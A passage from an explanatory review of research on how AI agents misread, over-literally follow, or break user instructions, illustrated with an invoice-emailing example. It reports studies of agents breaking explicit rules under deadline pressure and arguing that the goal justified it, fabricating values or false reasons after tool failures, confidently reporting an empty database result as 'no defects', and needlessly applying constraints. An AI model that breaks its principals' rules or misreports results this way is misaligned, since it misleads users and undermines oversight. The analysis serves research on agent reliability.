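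Norman defines a slip as an action the person did not intend, and he takes most intentions as given. This creates a deeper mismatch, because a misreading usually happens earlier, when the agent forms an intention from somebody else's words. If the agent wrongly decides that the user wants the draft and sends it, it has done what it intended, so Norman would not call the error a slip. Reason would call it a mistake, but that category also includes bad diagnoses and poor plans that have nothing to do with reading.

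Norman classifies two errors of intention as slips. In one, a person misjudges the situation, like the man without his glasses. In the other, the intention is too vague to specify the right object, as when someone puts the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. An agent whose plan is only "attach the March invoice" could similarly choose the wrong file.

An agent's written plan can sometimes show which kind of error occurred. If an agent emails the draft instead of "March invoice final", it made a slip if its plan named the final version and a mistake if its plan named the draft. Psychologists rarely have such a record, though a model's written plan may not reflect what determined its choice. The kind of error also affects whether anyone notices it. Norman argues that catching a slip requires comparing what the person intended with what happened. An agent that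 meant to send the draft would see that the draft had gone out and find nothing wrong. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason warns that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods.

### When the agent understood the rule

The public link may not belong in a list of misreadings. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, separates violations from errors. *OntoPret* (2025), a formal vocabulary for machines that interpret human behaviour, does the same because a machine should respond differently to a slip and a deliberate shortcut. The distinction also matters when people respond to agents. If the agent thought that a link counted as an attachment, the user can explain the phrase. If it understood the phrase but shared a link anyway, blocking uploads to public websites would be more useful than an explanation.

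According to Lewis, when one person has authority over another, what the first person says moves the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. On this account, the agent should have understood that "as an attachment" sets such a boundary and that a blocked mail server doesn't move it. If the user replied, "Then get it to her some other way," the boundary would move outwards. Lewis admits that his rule doesn't settle how far, but suggests that the actions closest to being permitted might become permitted first. A password-protected link seems closer than a public page. An agent that chose the public page after this reply would have misread a looser instruction. Without the reply, the agent either misjudged the original boundary or crossed it.

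To find out whether the agent understood the phrase, an investigator can repeat the task with a mail server that accepts attachments, and ask the agent in a separate session whether a public link would satisfy the request. If it attaches the file and answers "no", it probably understood. This isn't conclusive, because an agent that answers correctly in a separate session may still have interpreted the phrase differently during the task. Human cases can be just as unclear. Reason writes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

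A useful definition of violation requires only that the agent understood the instruction correctly, and an investigator can look for evidence of that in the agent's behaviour across several versions of the task. Some people will object that a program can't do anything deliberately, but this definition doesn't require a view about whether the agent has intentions or deserves blame.

This also means that goal pressure is a different sort of category from over-literal compliance. It describes a situation in which an agent may misread a rule, break it, or behave well. Other kinds of error can also be violations. If the system prompt told the agent never to guess an email address, making one up for Dana could be both an invented referent and a violation.

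### Three tests for a new category

More than sixty names are already in use, so a new category should need justification. One test is whether people who apply it independently reach the same answers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures that went unnoticed in a working agent system, reports no measure of agreement because it had no independent coders. The system's two operators, a human and an AI collaborator, classified the incidents themselves. An invented address should be fairly easy to code, because anyone can search the context for it. A violation will often be harder, because the coder has to judge what the agent understood.

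The errors in a new category should also occur under different conditions from those in other categories. To test this, a researcher can keep the instruction the same, change one feature of the situation, and see whether the error becomes less common. The table lists a possible change for each invoice error and a remedy to try.

| Category | Change that should reduce the error | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
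| Over-literal compliance | Rename the draft so that it no longer matches the request word for word | Have the agent check that a file suits its purpose |
| Invented referent | Add Dana to the address book | Make the email tool accept only saved addresses |
| Error under goal pressure | Let the mail server accept attachments | Give the agent a way to stop and report the problem |
| Context interference | Remove the morning's work on February | Start a new session for each invoice |
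| Context loss | Restore the instruction about the bookkeeper | Store standing instructions outside the summary |

These comparisons can prove an explanation wrong. If the agent sends February's invoice just as often when the morning's work is missing from its context, interference can't be the reason. The agent might instead be taking the first file in an alphabetical list, where February comes before March.

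The last test is whether the category has its own remedy. The operators in *When Errors Become Narratives* first sorted failures by the job or file in which they occurred, but the same faults kept appearing in unrelated jobs, so the categories neither predicted failures nor helped to prevent them. When they instead sorted errors by how they had escaped notice, a single program that searched for one faulty coding habit could protect every job. This evidence comes from one system, but it is a good argument for grouping errors by cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* groups them by where they appear in an agent's run, such as its reasoning or its use of tools, so two errors in the same group may need different repairs.

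The remedy also has to be specific to one kind of error. Asking the user to approve every email might catch all the invoice errors, so its success would not show whether they belong in separate categories. Restricting the email tool to saved addresses is more informative because it would stop the agent from writing to a Dana it had made up, but not from sending the draft to the real one.

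## Experiments on over-literal reading

Suppose a user tells an agent, "If you finish the report, send it," and at five o'clock the report is half done. Most people would take the instruction to also mean that the agent shouldn't send an unfinished report. But in classical logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the literal instruction neither requires nor forbids sending an unfinished report. An agent that kept to the literal meaning might therefore send the half-finished report if it also had a standing instruction to send all reports by five.

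A listener infers the fuller meaning by asking why the user mentioned a condition at all. "Send the report" would have been shorter, so whether the report is finished presumably matters. The user named no other condition, so this is presumably the only one, and the listener takes "if" to mean "if and only if". Linguists call this a perfected reading. It is an implicature in Grice's sense, so the user can cancel it by adding, "Otherwise, send what you have."

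But "if" doesn't always work this way. In "If you need the template, it's in the shared folder," the template is there whether or not the agent needs it. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals. Their grammar doesn't distinguish them from the first kind, so listeners have to rely on what they know about the world, such as that needing a file doesn't affect where it is stored.

### How people and models read "if"

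Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models on two kinds of "if" sentence in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, nobody had mowed it, and the question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. Someone who takes "if" to mean "only if" answers no. In another item, John isn't hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The question was whether there is pizza, and the expected answer was yes. Control items, in which the condition was true, tested the plain logic of "if".

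People and models did equally well on the controls. When the condition was false, people gave the expected answer for more than 88 percent of sentences like the one about the lawn and 57 percent of sentences like the one about the pizza. The models did much worse overall. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closely followed the truth table. Eight others read every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer for 97 percent of the lawn-type sentences and 17 percent of the pizza-type sentences. Neither the language nor training for step-by-step reasoning made a reliable difference.

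Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a "Decontextualization Bias", a tendency to rely on the form and literal meaning of a sentence without fully taking in its context. This describes the twelve models well but fits the eight less well, because "only if" is not the literal meaning of "if". Each group applied a single rule to every conditional, whatever the sentence was about.

The scoring also put literal readers at a disadvantage. A careful person could reply that Mary's words don't settle whether Paul got the money. The researchers could code people's answers as "undetermined", but they sorted the models' answers only into true and false. A model that treats the test question as a logic puzzle might still hold back a half-finished report in a real task. People were also divided over the pizza sentences. At a threshold of 0.8, only the lawn sentences are clear on average, so a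 model that misses the biscuit reading of a pizza sentence hasn't misread a clear sentence.

### Requirements that nobody mentions

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a better example of a clear sentence. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test in which only 5 of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

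*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday scenarios of this kind. Each scenario had an obvious cue, such as a short distance, and an unstated requirement that overrode it. Each also had four versions, which the table illustrates with the car wash example. The table also gives the models' average accuracy.

| Version | Illustration | Correct answers |
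|---|---|---|
| The requirement applies but is unstated | You want to wash your car | 83% |
| The same, with the requirement stated | "The car has to be at the car wash" | 93% |
| The same, with an irrelevant sentence instead | "The car wash has a blue sign" | 76% |
| The requirement no longer applies | You want to buy a gift card at the car wash | 73% |

Stating the requirement removed more than half of the errors. Adding an irrelevant sentence did not, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Rewording can therefore prevent mistakes on questions that people already understand. The gain varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 69 to 86 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 91 percent.

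The researchers then studied the internal activations of two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether the requirement applied. It was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of this signal correlated only weakly with how much each model preferred the correct answer (0.13 and 0.22). Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the requirement internally but don't reliably use it.

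In one test, researchers copied activations from a run whose prompt stated the requirement into a run whose prompt didn't. This multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by almost 600 on average in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

The evidence is suggestive but doesn't quite support the paper's title. A probe can pick up any regular difference between two sets of prompts, including differences in wording. The scenarios came from an earlier benchmark, and when Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of its pairs, they found that only four differed by a minimal edit. The copied activations also came from a prompt that spelled out the requirement. Copying them therefore shows that Qwen3-14B can use a requirement it has been given, but not that it had worked out the requirement and then ignored it.

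### When models are too cautious

A model may answer "drive" because it took the car into account or because it is biased towards driving. To distinguish these explanations, Li, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios as closely matched pairs. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, removes the need for a vehicle. Five people judged each version, and a scenario went into the test only if at least four agreed on the action in both versions. Of 141 scenarios, 100 passed. This rule is close to the reader test with a threshold of 0.8.

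Ten models then chose between the two actions. When the requirement applied, they respected it in 80 to 100 percent of trials. When it didn't apply, they acted as if it did in 12 to 39 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for the human raters. The raters' own answers decided which scenarios were kept, which makes their error rate look lower. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but applied one needlessly 18 percent of the time. "Too literal" describes only some of these errors, since driving next door to buy a gift card doesn't come from reading anything literally.

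Models still have trouble with the car wash problem. When an object had to be at the destination, they respected that requirement 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked about walking across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

An experiment with seven downloadable models suggests why. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for driving grew with distance in much the same way for both. Six models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car changed the distance at which they switched, but the answer still depended mostly on distance.

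Prompts that asked models to think step by step, list preconditions or break the goal into parts did little to improve results. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable improvement, of about four percentage points. Li, Krishnan and Padman had reported a worse effect, with such prompts making models apply requirements almost everywhere. Part of the difference may come from their use of a language model to grade the answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that when a model grader was told the hidden requirement, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers in cases where the requirement didn't apply. The 73 percent in the table may be too low for the same reason.

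### Reading instructions in order to act

Unlike the models described above, those in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) acted on one another's instructions. Three "Directors" each saw one side of a toy-block structure, and a "Builder" that couldn't see the target had to construct it in a text simulation. On each of 20 turns, every Director gave an instruction and the Builder followed one. The researchers told some Builders to take messages at face value and others to consider how well each message met Grice's standards for cooperative speech. Some Builders also had a tool that estimated how far each possible move would advance the goal.

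The table shows how many percentage points of the structure the team added with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder.

| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1-mini Directors, with tool | Without tool | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, with tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Face value | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Grice's standards | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

The pragmatic prompt helped in one case, raising the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points, and that result was barely statistically significant. With eight such comparisons in the table, one could easily be significant by chance. Without the tool, the same prompt was slightly worse than no guidance. The tool made a larger and more consistent difference, but few real agents have software that can check whether a move brings them closer to what the user wants.

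The experiment also provides little evidence about how agents read clear instructions, because the Directors often described their own side of the structure inaccurately. Wrong details made the Builder's moves more likely to fail. A single model that could see all three sides and choose from a list of legal moves finished more than 90 percent of the structure, so much of the trouble lay in the communication between models. The results don't show how much of that trouble came from bad instructions and how much from misreading. The experiment also had no human Builders for comparison.

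*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) cites research on a simpler case, in which an agent with a $10 budget for flour almost always refused to pay $10.01. The paper proposes a prompt that has the agent consider the user's goal, the type of rule and the consequences of each choice before it decides. A cent wouldn't matter to most shoppers, but some budgets are firm, and an agent that overspends without asking may break a rule its user meant exactly. As with the car wash example, tests of such a prompt should include a case where the literal reading is right, such as a shopper with exactly $10 on a prepaid card, to distinguish good judgment from a general willingness to overspend.

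### Why some developers want literal models

Developers have made some models more literal on purpose. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-4.1* says the company trained this 2025 model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than its predecessors, which guessed more freely at what people meant. As a result, the guide says, one firm, clear sentence will almost always correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* adds that the same precision can produce unexpected or incorrect results if an instruction is unclear or badly phrased.

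Anthropic made a similar change in 2025, when it trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely. It told customers who liked how earlier models went "above and beyond" that they might now have to ask for this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, from 2026, that model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next on its own or infer requests the user didn't make, so a developer who wants every section formatted the same way has to say "every section".

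Literal reading suits a company that runs the same tested prompt on thousands of documents and wants each one treated the same way. If the prompt asks for the total printed on each invoice, a model that corrects a total without flagging the change spoils the data, even if its arithmetic is right. Anthropic recommends literal behaviour where developers have tuned their prompts and need predictable results.

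Over-literal reading causes problems when the wording was never meant to be exact. Anthropic gives the example of a code-review prompt that asks for only serious problems. Earlier models followed this instruction loosely. Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the smaller bugs, but leave them out of its report. The developer then sees fewer bugs, even though the model is better at finding them. The problem is worse for people who chat with an agent, because they rarely test their wording.

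A literal reading is not always a misreading. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that if a user asks, "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even though the user may have wanted them made. Many human colleagues would do the same. Anthropic offers one prompt that makes the model act by default and another that makes it hold back, which is sensible if users differ in what they mean.

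Nor have models simply become more literal with each release. Anthropic lists literal instruction following among the distinctive traits of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of the newer Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The list mostly covers changes from earlier models, so Anthropic may have left the trait out only because it was no longer new. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a model that needs only brief instructions, does better when it knows the reason for a request, and occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email. These guides report what the companies have noticed and give no error rates for literal reading, so they are better evidence of what developers intend than of how often agents go wrong.

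### What carries over to agents

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how models handle meaning in context, describes tests that mostly use multiple-choice questions, short texts and dialogues. An agent's situation is easier in one respect, because it can look things up. The word DRAFT across the March invoice works much like a stated requirement, and models did better when someone stated the requirement. But the agent has to open the file first, and the word may be hard to pick out in a long context. An agent that gets it wrong also sends the email, whereas a person who reads the answer "walk" can notice the mistake and drive instead.

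For these reasons, the error rates shouldn't be applied to agents. The finding most likely to hold for agents is that an unstated requirement influences a model's choice without fully determining it, because this appeared across many models and in scenarios that people had checked. Researchers can also use the paired design to test agents. For example, they could ask an agent to send Dana the March invoice for payment, and in a second session ask it to send her the invoice so that she can correct the draft. An agent that always picks the file marked "final" would pass the first test and fail the second.

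Pragmatic ambiguity requires a context that allows several meanings, so it is a poor label for these errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues excluded scenarios in which people found both actions acceptable, which left only one acceptable action in each context. The models lacked a pragmatic skill, but the sentences weren't ambiguous. The pizza sentences are closer to being ambiguous, because people disagreed about them.

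The distinction affects how developers check their prompts. Anthropic advises them to show a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, reasoning that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This is a good way to catch ambiguity, but it won't show that an agent will misread a question like the one about the car wash, which wouldn't confuse the colleague. To find such misreadings, the developer has to run the prompt and look at what the agent does.

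## Experiments on invented files, names and identifiers

An agent that emails a made-up address has invented something, whereas a model that recommends walking to the car wash has overlooked something the task needs. Researchers usually call such invention hallucination, but the term covers three situations, and the instruction is at fault in only one.

| Situation | Example | Is the instruction at fault? |
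|---|---|---|
| The instruction names something that doesn't exist | The user asks for a list sorted by "Company eye", and the list has no such column | Yes, it takes the column for granted |
| The instruction names something real, and the agent makes up its identifier | The agent looks up the bonding station as "BOND-1", but its code is S4 | No |
| The agent assumes something nobody mentioned | The agent fixes a bug by adding a software package that doesn't exist | No |

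Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, describe the column and the package, and Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes the station.

The request to sort by "Company eye" has only one reading, so it isn't ambiguous, but anyone who opens the list can see that nobody can carry it out. Its fault is a false presupposition, which, on Lewis's account, a listener should object to. The missing Dana could belong in either of the first two rows. If nobody called Dana works for the client, the request presupposes a person who doesn't exist. If she does work there but isn't in the address book, the request is sound and the agent has made up an identifier for a real person.

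People rarely know the identifiers that software uses, so their requests usually omit them. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in office software such as Slack and Google Calendar. In 147 tasks, the agent had to look up an identifier missing from the request. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 76 percent of all 224 tasks, so agents can often find missing identifiers. The scores don't show how many failures involved made-up identifiers.

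### Requests for things that aren't there

MIRAGE-Bench sorts hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the session history, or what the agent can currently observe. Clicking a button that isn't on the page belongs to the last group. Because agents behave differently from run to run, Zhang and colleagues saved the whole context just before a likely error, then gave every model that same context and asked for its next action.

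Part of the test gives the agent goals it can't reach. Many of these tasks came from an existing set of office tasks whose designers had put random two-word names into the final step. An agent running GPT-4o found the right page for the "Company eye" task and selected the column "Company". A person might have done the same, taking "eye" for a typo, but the agent's written reasoning didn't mention the difference. In a clearer example, an agent asked to sort by "Heavy shoulder" clicked on an element of the page and commented that it was assuming this was the right column.

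A language model, o4-mini, scored each action. An agent received 2 points for reporting that the task was impossible, 1 for continuing to search, and 0 for acting as if the task were possible. The hallucination rate is the share of actions that scored 0. When the goal was unreachable, the rate was 41 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 percent for GPT-4o and 65 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Most models did worse on unreachable goals than on any other part of the test.

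These figures overstate how often the models invented things, because an agent also scored zero if it skipped the impossible step and carried on. One agent, for example, was about to order six laptops without a requested setting that the form didn't offer. The scores are rough, since o4-mini agreed with human annotators on only 76 percent of a sample of 160 actions. The researchers also picked moments when errors were likely, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

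In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in simulated households. Each model received a task and a list of the objects in the room, and wrote goals for a robot to carry out. The researchers either removed an object that the task needed or replaced the whole room, so a model might be asked to put soap into a washing machine when the room contained only a table and a plate. In both cases, they counted a refusal or an empty plan as correct.

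The table gives results for five of the models in VirtualHome, the harder of two simulators. "Missing objects used" is the share of absent objects that appeared in a model's goals. "Refused" is the share of answers without invented objects that were refusals or empty plans.

| Model | Object removed: missing objects used | Refused | Room replaced: missing objects used | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
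| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 6% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 7% | 60% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 9% | 62% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 55% | 3% | 68% | 17% |

The low refusal rates after a single object is removed are hard to interpret, because a sensible helper might do the part of the task that is still possible. They are more troubling when the whole room is wrong for the task. Models that avoided inventing an object often gave the robot something else to do. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, turned on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and told the robot to pick up a pair of trousers.

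Some models wrote that an object was missing and then used it anyway. A small DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the washing machine wasn't on the list, then continued, "perhaps the washing machine is part of the scene". More reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 47 percent of the missing objects in the replaced rooms with its reasoning mode off and 62 percent with it on.

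The wording of the tasks may also matter. In the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, no model used more than 26 percent of the missing objects when the room was wrong for the task. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this is because BEHAVIOR's tasks spell out each object and movement. VirtualHome's tasks are more like ordinary requests. Writing an email, for example, involves a computer and a keyboard that the user may not mention, so a model has to fill in those objects to do the task. Filling in objects this way causes errors when they aren't in the room.

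### The station called BOND-1

Chethan, who works at Siemens, came across the second situation in the table while building an agent to answer questions about factories. The agent ran on the model Qwen3-32B and worked with data from a simulated aerospace production line with six stations, numbered S1 to S6. A user asked for defect trends at the bonding station, which is S4, but the agent searched the database for "BOND-1" and got no rows. It concluded that the station had recorded no defects and reported that its quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

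The question was clear to anyone who knew the factory. Someone who didn't know the code would have looked it up or asked, and probably wouldn't have written "BOND-1" in a report without checking it.

To measure how often this happened, Chethan put 72 ordinary questions to the same model, 12 for each of six simulated industries. The tools accepted any text as an identifier. In 31 cases, or 43 percent, the model made one up, such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" for a pharmaceutical company's compression station or "PICK-ZONE-A" for part of a warehouse. The rate ranged from 33 to 50 percent across the industries. The model used an identifier that matched the database for only 14 questions, and 3 of those identifiers were right for a different industry. The paper is inconsistent about 27 searches that returned nothing. Chethan attributes them to made-up identifiers in the text but counts them separately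 as valid searches in the table of results.

Chethan then repeated the questions with tools that accepted only the identifiers in use, each listed with what it stood for. All 72 results were correct. The model made up no identifiers, but this was guaranteed because the software rejected any that weren't on the list. The figure from the first run is hard to generalise because it comes from one model and one author's simulations, and Chethan warns against applying it to other models.

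Chethan also concedes that a plain list of allowed values would probably have removed most of the errors. But a plain list doesn't show which station does the bonding. An agent choosing from S1 to S6 might pick S3, the riveting station, and get back real data about the wrong machines, which could be harder to spot than an empty result. The descriptions attached to the codes may therefore have mattered more for choosing the right station than for preventing made-up ones, but the experiment changed the allowed values and the descriptions at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

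Restricting models to a fixed list also reduces invented tools. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts meant to provoke bad tool calls, using 60 prompts per model through each of two interfaces. One interface restricted the model to a fixed list of tools, while the other described the tools and let the model write its call freely. The models called nonexistent tools, such as "wipe_disk", 34 times through the free interface and 3 times through the fixed one, with all 3 coming from two of the smallest models. Claude Opus 4.8 invented no tools through either interface, but with the fixed list it made no call at all on 70 percent of the prompts, so caution explains part of its result.

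Giving an agent a list of tools doesn't control what it enters into them. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes calls to nonexistent tools from calls to real tools with undefined fields or unsupported values. Dana's made-up address is an unsupported value, but it is formatted like an email address, so an email tool that checks only the format will accept it.

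### From a gap to a confident report

The BOND-1 error happened in four steps. First, the tool needed a code, but the user had given a name. Second, the model supplied "BOND-1", which was plausible because factories often use codes like that. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn to guess like this in training for conversation, where a likely answer is often welcome, but they didn't test the idea. Third, the database accepted the code and returned an empty result instead of an error. Fourth, the agent treated the empty result as information about the station and wrote a confident report.

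Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the last two steps separately. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for an exact value, such as a bank balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. The call was correct, so the model had nothing to invent until the tool responded. They then counted how often the model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for not answering.

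Under the main prompt, the model never did either when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with a "redacted" label, the model did one or the other 45.3 percent of the time. For empty results, the rate was 8.1 percent. The model therefore handled failures honestly when the tool reported them, but was much less reliable when it had to notice them itself.

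An empty result looks like a valid answer when the question is about defects, but not when it is about a bank balance. The low rate for empty results may therefore not mean that BOND-1 was bad luck, and questions about whether anything has gone wrong may be especially risky. The error is also easy to miss, which may help explain why public bug reports rarely record it.

Sethi and colleagues made the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer and told it to choose "FAILED" if the tool had returned nothing usable. This cut the share of misleading answers across all types of failure from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. In the factory, however, the agent would also report a failure for a station that really had gone a week without defects, because the instructions count every empty result as a failure. The database needs to return different responses for "no such station" and "no defects at this station".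 Chethan's final design does this by rejecting "BOND-1" before the search runs and sending back the valid codes, after which the agent tries again with S4.

A similar intervention helped in HEAL. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B only that its answer was inconsistent with the room, the share of missing objects it used in the replaced rooms fell from 66 to 59 percent. When they named the missing objects, the share fell to 25 percent.

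### What newer models do

Most of the models in MIRAGE-Bench and HEAL date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates shouldn't be taken as current. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task the agent could complete and another in which a single change, such as a missing detail or tool, meant that it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. An agent that acted at random would get at most 25 percent. The pairs cover eight reasons not to act, including conflicting evidence and high stakes, so the scores don't show how often the models invented something.

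The most recent results concern false presuppositions. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a tool's result as the objection that Lewis's theory calls for. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and adds, "It is empty," but the folder's record shows one item. Twenty-seven earlier agents that reliably acted when such claims were true went ahead in 28 percent of runs when the claim was false. When the user didn't say the folder was empty, they deleted it in 67 percent of runs, apparently because nothing had prompted them to check. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted on a false claim.

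The new models were just as careful when a user asked them to cancel "the" reservation for Sophia Silva and the search results showed one reservation but gave a total of two. They opened the second reservation every time and then cancelled neither. Most of the 36 earlier agents tested usually cancelled the one shown.

This is a large improvement, but the tasks involved records that exist, so the experiments don't show whether the same models would make up an address for Dana or a code for the bonding station. They do show how much a careful agent depends on its tools. When the search returned only the first reservation, with no sign of another, the three new models cancelled it in 93 to 100 percent of runs. Those cancellations shouldn't count as inventions, because nothing in the tool's description suggested that there might be a second reservation.

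Zhao and colleagues prove that a better model can't solve this problem by searching more carefully. If every search returns the same result whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely to act in both cases before it asks the user. They also tested this in a simulated shop by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also checked the customer's street, agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with only one matching customer, as long as the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

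## Experiments on agents whose goal conflicts with a rule

An agent under goal pressure can see a real way to finish its task, but a rule forbids it. This differs from a task the agent can't complete without making something up, such as emailing an invoice to Dana when the address book has no Dana. To study the conflict between goal and rule, researchers give an agent a task and a clear rule, and set up the experiment so that no permitted action completes the task. The right response is to stop and explain why the task can't be completed within the rule.

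*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, when the fastest train arrives five hours late. An agent that books a flight has broken the rule, but the booking doesn't show whether it misread the rule or decided that the deadline mattered more.

### Keeping rules under pressure

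Jiang and Tang built 1,000 tasks, each with explicit rules. Most came from three existing tests: TravelPlanner (planning trips), WebArena (using realistic copies of websites) and ToolBench (calling outside services). They added 50 medical scenarios of their own. They ran the tasks at low and high pressure. The high-pressure versions added cues such as an urgent deadline. Some tasks were impossible within the rules.

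At each step, a checker recorded the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied, and the run's rule-keeping score was the average over all steps. If two rules apply throughout a ten-step run and the agent breaks one of them only at the last step, the run scores 0.95. A single forbidden flight at the end of a long run therefore barely lowers the score.

Goal success was the share of runs in which the agent either reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or correctly refused an impossible task and explained why. GPT-4o also scored the agents' written reasoning for "rationalisation" on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 0 meant a principled refusal, 2 meant the agent broke a rule through confusion or forgetting, and 5 meant the agent argued that the goal justified the violation.

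| Model | Rule-keeping, low pressure | Rule-keeping, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 | 4.6 |

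All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. But they also failed many checks under low pressure, so pressure explains only part of their rule-breaking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Jiang and Tang argue that agents give up rules to succeed. GPT-4o fits this account, since its goal success rose as its rule-keeping fell. Llama-3-70B fits it weakly. The other three models completed fewer tasks under pressure, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rule-keeping fell the most. Even GPT-4o's improvement is hard to interpret, because correct refusals also count as successes.

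They also conclude that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, because small models forget rules while capable ones construct arguments for breaking them. The GPT-4o judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.3 percent of 300 transcripts, so its scores probably describe the written reasoning fairly well. That agreement doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the violations. GPT-4o had the second-highest goal success under low pressure and kept more rules under high pressure than any other model. Its score fell by 23 percent, about the same as the smallest model's (24 percent).

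In a more direct test, the agents criticised their own plans before acting. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rule-keeping fell from 0.545 to 0.529 and its rationalisation score rose to 4.8, while Qwen3-32B's rule-keeping rose from 0.328 to 0.334. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show that more reasoning leads to more violations, but they suggest that self-criticism does little to prevent them.

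Jiang and Tang tried three other remedies. Repeating the rules prominently in the system prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score under high pressure to 0.409 but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.511. Checking a plan against the rules before the agent carried it out improved results by only 3.2 percent in preliminary tests.

The third remedy, which Jiang and Tang call pressure isolation, splits the work between two model calls. The first reads the user's messages and the tools' error reports and writes a neutral summary, and the second plans from that summary alone. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score under high pressure from 0.468 to 0.558. GPT-4o's score rose only to 0.561, and Qwen3-32B's only to 0.354. Jiang and Tang take the improvement as evidence that agents break rules because they perceive pressure. But a summary also removes clutter from the context, which might help an agent keep track of its rules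 even if urgency had no effect on the agent.

### A later paper with the same results

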